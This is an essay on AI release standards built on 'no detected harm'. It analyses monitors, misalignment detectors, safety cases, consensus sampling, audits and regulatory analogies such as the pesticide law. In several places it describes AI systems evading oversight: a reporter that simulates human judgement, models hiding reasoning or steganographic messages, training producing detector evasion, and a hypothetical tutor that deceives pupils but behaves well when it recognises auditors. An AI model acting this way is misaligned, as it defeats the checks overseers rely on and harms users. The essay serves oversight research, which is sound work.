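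Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to write informative reasoning made their behaviour easier to predict, including in models whose reasoning had already become less useful. The paper distinguishes reasoning that leaves out relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form nobody can follow. According to the paper, the first problem is especially serious because a better monitor can't recover information that isn't there. It is still unclear whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

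### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an early statement of the problem for AI. Its example is a SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

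People can understand simple plans, but not the complicated ones that might be needed against a clever thief. One such plan might save the diamond. Another might let the thief take it and leave a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Because people judge the plans by what a detector will show, the system has no reason to prefer the plan that saves the diamond if the videos look the same. It could choose a plan that fools them without any wish to deceive.

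The system must have information about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how to extract that information. A natural idea is to train an extra part of the system, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

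But this training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* answers from what the system itself has worked out. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give identical answers on the training cases, where people are right. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it copies them and gets a better score.

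Christiano and colleagues treat a training method as inadequate if they can describe even one plausible case where it fails. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but it gives no estimate of how often real systems would learn to be human simulators.

### The incentive not to look

A developer can also keep detected harm low by not looking for it. This is easier than hiding harm and much easier to defend, since a company that has never run a test can truthfully say it knows of no problem. The standard also rewards not looking, because a less sensitive detector lets more systems pass.

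Suppose a developer could run a new test for 5. It thinks there is an even chance that the test will reveal 40 units of harm, which it would then have to remove at 3 a unit. Testing therefore costs, on average,

5 + 0.5 × 40 × 3 = 65

If the developer doesn't test, an outsider has a 20 per cent chance of finding the harm if it exists, and the regulator will then charge a fine of 5 a unit. The average cost of not testing is

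0.5 × 0.2 × 40 × 5 = 20

The developer saves 45 by not testing. Testing would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded 16.25 per unit. If the regulator fined only companies that *knew* about the harm, testing would never pay, however high the fine.

Companies also have reasons to look for harm. Fixing a problem before release is usually cheaper than fixing it afterwards, and a company may lose users if they find the problem first. OpenAI added a test for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, even though the result might embarrass it. A test can also be missing for innocent reasons. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody decided not to build a test or nobody had thought of it. The development risk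 defence avoids this difficulty because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, whatever the company's motives.

### Tests kept out of training

The best reply to the argument is that a detector can stay useful if nobody trains against it. MacDermott's *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a simple example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10 per cent of them work. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail. But any misaligned model that fails could pass after a slight change that leaves it misaligned.

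If the developer uses the test in training, training will probably change a misaligned model just enough to pass. The chance that the finished model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. Suppose the developer instead runs the test only after training, throws away any model that fails, and starts again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass. So half of the models that pass are aligned.

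MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the question, so anyone who wants the money can look up the answer.

The calculation assumes that each idea has a separate 10 per cent chance of working. One commenter on the post objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together, because alignment might turn out to be easy or hard. Suppose there is an even chance that one idea in five works and an even chance that none does. The average is still 10 per cent, and if the first model passes, it is still 50 per cent likely to be aligned. But if none of the ideas works, the developer keeps trying until a misaligned model passes by mistake. If the developer never gives up, the model it releases has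 only a 35 per cent chance of being aligned. If a model passes after ten failures in a row, the chance is about 19 per cent. A regulator who sees only the passing result can't tell whether it came on the first try or after many failures, so the developer should also have to report how many models failed.

Developers also learn from failures. If they use each result to choose what to try next, information from the test gradually gets into the training. MacDermott accepts this but thinks the effect is usually much weaker than training on the test directly. The reply also holds only if the test is good enough and some of the developers' ideas work. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment only to about 2 per cent.

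Keeping every detector out of training would go too far. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour people want. A company that teaches a chatbot to be polite has to reward replies that *look* polite to somebody. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, argues that developers should train on some stand-ins and keep others out of training, because what they leave out determines what they can still measure. That seems right. A company could train on one set of checks for sycophancy and keep another for the release decision, though it would need to replace the second set as staff learned what was in it.

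### More detectors and bigger penalties

Several detectors are better than one if they have different blind spots. Suppose a model in MacDermott's example must pass two tests of the same quality that make mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass both, so a model that passed would have a 90 per cent chance of being aligned.

Extra detectors also make harm harder to hide. If hiding a unit of harm takes 1 unit of effort per detector, hiding it from four takes 4, so removing it becomes easier if that takes only 3. Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test, but it could not have made the cars meet the limit on every road where somebody might measure them.

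Using several detectors doesn't help if one trick fools them all. Christiano and colleagues think it wise to install many independent sensors in the vault, but they don't want to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every one. They think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Their worry is about systems that can make plans people don't understand, so it applies less to a chatbot that flatters its users.

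In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues that the misalignment researchers have seen so far has been easy to find, partly because models showed their bad reasoning openly. He expects later models to hide it better. He suggests that examining a model's internals might then be more reliable than watching its behaviour, because a more capable model may be better at acting well in a test without being better at not thinking about the test. That advantage could disappear if developers trained the model against what they found inside.

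Penalties for concealment work when people who might hide harm expect to get caught and can afford to pay. But the average chance of discovery can be misleading, because a developer will choose the safest way to hide. Suppose the ordinary method costs 1 a unit and the regulator discovers it half the time. With a fine of 5 a unit, hiding costs 3.5 on average, which is more than removing the harm. If another method costs 1.5 and the regulator discovers it only a tenth of the time, hiding costs 2 on average, which is less than removing the harm. Rewards for whistleblowers can help, because an employee may know about a method that no inspector would find.

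Penalising concealment in training is harder, because the penalty applies only to concealment that the detector finds, and what it misses can still earn full reward. A study by the research group FAR.AI, cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The outcome depended partly on the detector's accuracy, much as the cost model would suggest.

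### Does this apply to every standard?

If Nanda is right that all training uses stand-ins, then Goodhart's law is a reason for care with any measurable standard. Schools teach to exams, and companies required to submit safety documents may produce many of them without making their systems safer. But rejecting every standard that people could game would leave no standards at all.

A standard of no detected harm is especially easy to game because a developer can pass without presenting any evidence of safety. It passes whether it has removed the harm, hidden it or never looked for it. The developer often chooses the detector as well, so it can choose one that is unlikely to find the harm.

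The damage this does depends on the reading. On the evidential reading, people can allow for concealment. If one system in five is harmful and a test flags half of those, a system that passes has about an 11 per cent chance of being harmful. If developers hide half of the harmful systems the test would have caught, that chance rises to about 16 per cent. A board that suspects concealment can use the higher figure or ask for a test that the developer hasn't seen.

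The permission reading has no such allowance, so a company benefits from concealing harm for as long as the harm stays hidden. Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States for about seven years before it had to admit what the software did.

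## Standards that could replace or repair it

Volkswagen could sell its diesel cars because regulators relied on a test that the cars could recognise. A better rule would take account of how good the detector is, as well as what it reports:

*A developer may deploy a system only if its detectors would find any harm above level R with probability at least 1 − α, by date T, while people can still reverse it.*

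If the detectors find such harm, the developer must withdraw the system. This is a rule about release, not a definition of safety, so a system that meets it can still turn out to be unsafe.

R is the most harm that people are prepared to accept. They have to choose it before they learn what the detector can do, or they will be tempted to set it at the detection limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating how much harm each way of releasing a model would add to what would happen anyway, and comparing that with an acceptable range. In its cyberattack example, the most advanced models of June 2026 exceeded the range if released through a public API, and only internal company use was clearly below it. The paper presents these figures as an illustration and calls for better data to replace them.

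α is the chance that the detectors miss harm above R. If one system in five is harmful and α is 5 per cent, about 1.2 per cent of the systems that pass will still be harmful, assuming no false alarms.

The rule needs a date because some harm appears late, and the date has to come early enough for people to act. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites David Collingridge's dilemma that by the time people understand what a technology does, it is often hard to change. The rule allows a release only if people can learn the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

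Withdrawing a system doesn't always reverse the harm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "canary" stage, in which an updated agent runs with limited traffic or permissions before it fully replaces the old one, but warns that restoring the old version does not undo irreversible effects outside the system. If an agent has published someone's medical records, for example, nobody can make them private again. For harm like that, T has to fall before the release.

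### An AI tutor

Suppose a company wants to sell schools an AI mathematics tutor. Teachers worry that it will leave some pupils with serious misconceptions, such as that dividing always makes a number smaller. A regulator sets R at one pupil in 1,000, α at 5 per cent and T at the end of the first term. The company starts with 20,000 pupils. At the end of term, teachers interview a random sample and check the transcripts to see whether any misconceptions came from the tutor. If they catch four in five cases, they need to interview

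3 / (0.8 × 0.001) = 3,750

pupils. If the tutor harms exactly one pupil in 1,000, about 20 will have misconceptions by then, and their teachers can correct them the following term. A school that dismissed its mathematics teachers when the tutor arrived would not meet the last condition.

Reducing α takes relatively little extra work. Lowering it from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make the chance of missing the harm 50 times smaller, and would require about 8,600 interviews, 2.3 times as much work for the teachers.

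Now suppose the tutor also causes a *late* harm, because some pupils who use it never learn to work through a problem alone. If only a tenth of these cases show by the end of the first term, the teachers would need to interview 37,500 pupils, more than are using the tutor. The regulator could move T to the end of the year. If half the cases show by then and pupils can still catch up, 7,500 interviews are enough. If no cases show for five years, many pupils will have left school before anyone can help them, so no date meets both conditions. The company would then need an early marker, such as a termly test that pupils take without the tutor. Without one, the rule blocks the release even if the tutor is excellent.

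A *thin* harm is harder to handle. Suppose ten million pupils eventually use the tutor, and it raises the share who develop an anxiety disorder each year from 5 to 5.01 per cent. That is 1,000 more pupils a year, but only one in 10,000 users, which is well below R. The regulator could set a lower R for this harm, but a trial with a 95 per cent chance of detecting the increase would need about 124 million pupils in each group. No company could run that trial, whether for an AI tutor or a new textbook.

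The regulator therefore has to accept some thin harm or allow almost nothing. Auditors can find some of this harm by looking for a mechanism, such as conversations in which the tutor humiliates pupils. Beyond that, the regulator can only weigh the possible harm against the benefits. The threshold reading also permits such harm, but the repaired rule requires someone to state that a harm rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable, and parents can object that this could mean 10,000 children.

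Some harms are *hidden*. Suppose the tutor tells pupils they are weaker than they are so that their parents buy extra lessons, but stops whenever it recognises an auditor's account. Tests from those accounts would have a sensitivity of zero. Interviews with real pupils would work better, because the tutor doesn't know which pupils the teachers will choose. But the rule depends on an estimate of sensitivity, and concealment can make that estimate wrong. Planting known cases doesn't fully solve this, because auditors can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of. Penalties for concealment help, but if the company can't show that its detectors would catch a system that hides harm, the regulator should treat the rule as unmet.

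### Deciding when to stop testing

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents something close to a formal version of this rule. A developer can use its method to determine when the probability that the next session will reveal a *new kind* of failure has fallen below a chosen level ε. The method assumes the developer can fix or plan for the kinds already seen.

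The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the probability of a new kind of failure in each session is below ε. Each session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε, and each session with one multiplies it by ε. If the true probability is ε or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is good evidence that the probability is lower. With ε at 10 per cent, that takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The developer can check the total after every session and stop at any time without invalidating the result, which isn't true of many ordinary statistical tests.

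Real systems fail in many ways, so testing takes longer. On a set of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the full method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10 per cent, and almost one session in ten might still reveal a new kind of failure. The bound also counts a clumsy error message and a deleted database equally, unless the developer counts only serious failures.

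Li and colleagues also tried an automated judge, with reliable checks on only some sessions. In one version, this cut the number of reliable checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. With this method, their guarantee holds only if every real failure has at least some fixed chance of a reliable check. A harm that no available check can detect doesn't meet this condition, so more testing won't reveal it.

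### Putting the burden on the developer

Another standard would require developers to show that a system is safe. Who has the burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that out of 100 systems, tests prove 50 safe and five harmful. Of the 45 in doubt, 40 are safe and five are harmful. Putting the burden on developers would block all 45, so the public would avoid five harmful systems but lose 40 safe ones. This is better than putting the burden on the regulator, which would allow all 45, if a harmful system does more than eight times as much damage as a safe one does good.

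Since 1996, American pesticide law has put the burden of proof on those who say a product is safe. The statute, as published by govinfo, treats a pesticide residue in food as unsafe unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has set a legal limit for it, called a *tolerance*, or granted an exemption. The agency may set a tolerance only if it finds "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all the ways people are exposed to the residue. For some effects, it must add a tenfold margin to protect children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. The law also gave the EPA ten years to reassess every tolerance already in force.

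"No harm" is less strict than it sounds. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) notes that the report accompanying the law interpreted "no harm" as a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

This law uses detection sensibly. The agency can set a tolerance only if there is a practical way to measure the residue, and the tolerance can't be lower than that method can detect. If a residue is safe only at levels too low to measure, the agency can't lawfully set a tolerance for it. Poor detection therefore counts against approval, as it does under the repaired rule.

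The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how this can go wrong. Campaigners petitioned the agency in 2007. According to the Ninth Circuit's *League of United Latin Am. Citizens v. Regan* (2021), the agency spent more than a decade collecting evidence of harm and repeatedly found that it could not conclude the tolerances were safe, but it left them in place. The court ordered it to revoke or change them within 60 days. Judge Bybee wrote in dissent that the majority had misallocated "the risk of nonpersuasion", meaning who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The agency then banned the insecticide on all food crops. In 2023 another appeals court held that this was also a mistake, because the agency could have kept the uses that met the safety standard, according to a Justia summary. So even when the law puts the burden on the manufacturer, a manufacturer whose product is already on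 the market may still benefit from delay.

For AI, the usual proposal is a safety case. In the version proposed in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. The developer could support this claim by arguing that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI became more powerful.

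By 2026 the first argument, from inability, was weakening. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that it will probably stop working for the most capable systems. Businesses that build products on a model would like a case showing that it is safe in any setting because it is aligned, but the paper identifies no such case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that there are significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed from older safety-critical industries.

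The developer also has a reason to persuade itself that its model is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to show that its model can't carry out cyberattacks, so it tests the model on tasks that are less likely to bring out that ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. This seems useful and likely to take little extra work, because someone trying to prove danger will look for the tests that the developer left out.

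### Guarantees that don't depend on inspecting outputs

A safety case still depends largely on detectors, whereas *consensus sampling* does not inspect the output for harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can hide a message in a picture so well that nobody can detect it from the picture alone. But the model that hid the message was much more likely than an honest model to produce that exact picture, and a computer can compare those probabilities.

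Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe, though nobody knows which. The procedure picks a model at random, takes an answer from it, and calculates how likely each model was to give that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the three are 2, 3 and 4 in a million, it accepts the answer 83 per cent of the time. If they are 2, 4 and 1,000 in a million, because the third model is unsafe, it accepts the answer less than 1 per cent of the time. After a fixed number of rejections, m, it gives no answer.

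Kalai and colleagues prove that with consensus sampling, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most m times the average for the two safest models. This holds for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. If the two safest models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of hiding a message and m is 10, the chance is at most one in 100 million. The guarantee is useless for common faults, because ten times a 5 per cent risk is 50 per cent. In his talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai therefore recommends the method for harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as planting a security flaw in code.

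The main drawback is that the procedure may refuse to answer. How often it refuses depends on the safe models' overlap, meaning how often they would give the same answers with similar probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after m rounds is at most 0.9^m. Reducing that limit to below 1 per cent takes 44 rounds, which also makes the limit on risk 44 times higher than with one round. Ordinary language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers. In a small experiment with 30 image prompts, where one source in three hid a credit card number, the procedure never returned a picture with a hidden number. It refused 37 per cent of the prompts with one round and none with four.

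This procedure might block the tutor's hidden sales pitch if two honest tutors took part. But the guarantee covers one answer at a time, and Kalai and colleagues exclude social harms and harms that arise over many interactions. Pupils could still fail to learn to work alone, even if every answer were honest.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a system that has no incentive to hide anything. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would record most claims as things someone said, so that it would learn to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. Training would reward it for fitting the evidence and never for what happens after people use its predictions. A separate safeguard would withhold any answer the predictor estimated would raise the risk of a specified harm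 too much.

They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × F

F is the largest share of untrained, randomly initialised predictors that is dangerous at any one level of error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If F were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines once we assume that C exists, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that F is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor lets a chatbot harm 100 users by misjudging 100 messages to each. If the errors are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The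 errors might well occur together, since one false belief about vulnerable people could cause them all.

The paper acknowledges that neither number can be calculated in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could show that F is large but not that it is small. The theorem also does not cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggests that tutors weaken pupils' skills after five years, an honest predictor may not foresee it. The design could reduce deliberate concealment, but nobody can yet use the theorem to approve a product.

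### Precaution

Where harm would be irreversible, a regulator could refuse permission without waiting for proof. European courts already allow something like this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a ruling that the precautionary principle justifies restrictions when studies leave a risk uncertain but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, provided the restrictions are objective and non-discriminatory. The paper argues that the principle would also help states defend restrictions on AI products that could do irreversible damage.

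The case for precaution is that a mistaken delay usually costs less than a mistaken catastrophe. The best-known objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that a strict version forbids everything:

1. Nobody may choose an option that might cause serious, irreversible harm.
2. Releasing a medical AI system might kill patients through its errors.
3. Withholding it might kill patients whom it would have saved.
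4. So nobody may release the system or withhold it.

This objection doesn't apply to the European ruling, because the ruling permits restrictions without requiring them. A stricter principle could apply only above some probability of harm, but then someone has to estimate that probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) argues, about AI welfare, that if we can't tell whether a system's chance of being sentient is above the threshold, we can't tell whether the principle applies. The same is true of the chance that a new model will escape human control.

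Step 1 should require people to compare the harms of acting and not acting. The pesticide law does this in a limited way. It lets the agency keep some existing tolerances that fail the usual test if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk or prevents significant disruption to the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk may be at most ten times the normal yearly limit, and the lifetime risk at most twice the normal lifetime limit. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that their safeguard assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where it isn't.

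After that comparison, precaution still matters when a release might permanently end people's ability to correct their mistakes and they would learn something by delaying it. The schools could probably recover from a bad mathematics tutor, so precaution gives little reason to ban it.

### Release now and compensate later

A more permissive approach would let developers release systems but make them insure against harm that comes to light later. Users would get useful products sooner, victims could still be paid if the developer went bankrupt, and insurers might charge careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

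Catastrophes are harder to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier AI companies could form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, to cover one another's losses. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. If the losses would bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry could pay the remainder.

But insurance needs good detectors too, because its price depends on an estimate of the risk. If a disaster would cost €100 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the expected loss is €100 million a year. If experts can say only that the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from €1 million to €1 billion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, which makes such bonds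 hard to sell.

Compensation works reasonably well for late harm if companies pay into a fund from the start. The tutor's maker might no longer exist in five years, but the fund could still pay for extra teaching. Compensation works less well for thin harm, because none of the 1,000 extra pupils with anxiety could prove that the tutor was responsible, though a fund could pay for school counsellors without identifying those pupils. It does nothing for harm that stays hidden, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most people. Compensation is therefore best added to the repaired rule, to cover harm below R and harm that the detectors miss.

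### Who chooses the detector

All these standards require someone to decide which harms to look for and how hard to look. AI developers currently make most of these decisions. *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November 2026, objects that a developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. That leaves the company whose conduct is in doubt to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is a question for society. The paper accepts that developers' safeguards are necessary and doesn't try to measure how well they work.

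Developers know their systems best and run some tests that an outsider might never think of. But they also gain the most from a clean result, and a company can choose a weak test without breaking any rule.

Outside auditors have less reason than developers to favour a weak test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, which they say the leading developers should reach soon, gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less dependent on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

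Their proposal would let auditors choose the measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. Automatic expiry suits AI better than an annual certificate because a company could retrain its tutor the week after the audit. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain business from the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong.

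Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developer hires and pays them, because an auditor known for finding problems may lose customers. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

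A public body can answer to the people who bear the risk, but it may be slow or give in to political pressure. For years, the pesticide agency had the legal power to act on chlorpyrifos and didn't use it. Officials may also know too little about the newest models to design good tests.

It is probably best to divide the work. A public body should set R, α and T, because these express how much risk people will accept. Independent auditors should choose the tests, keep some of them secret from the developer, and measure how much harm the tests miss. The developer should provide access and disclose every problem it knows about. For the tutor, the education ministry would set the limit at one pupil in 1,000, and the auditors would decide which pupils to interview and what to ask them. If the auditors could not interview enough pupils by the end of term, the company would have to wait.
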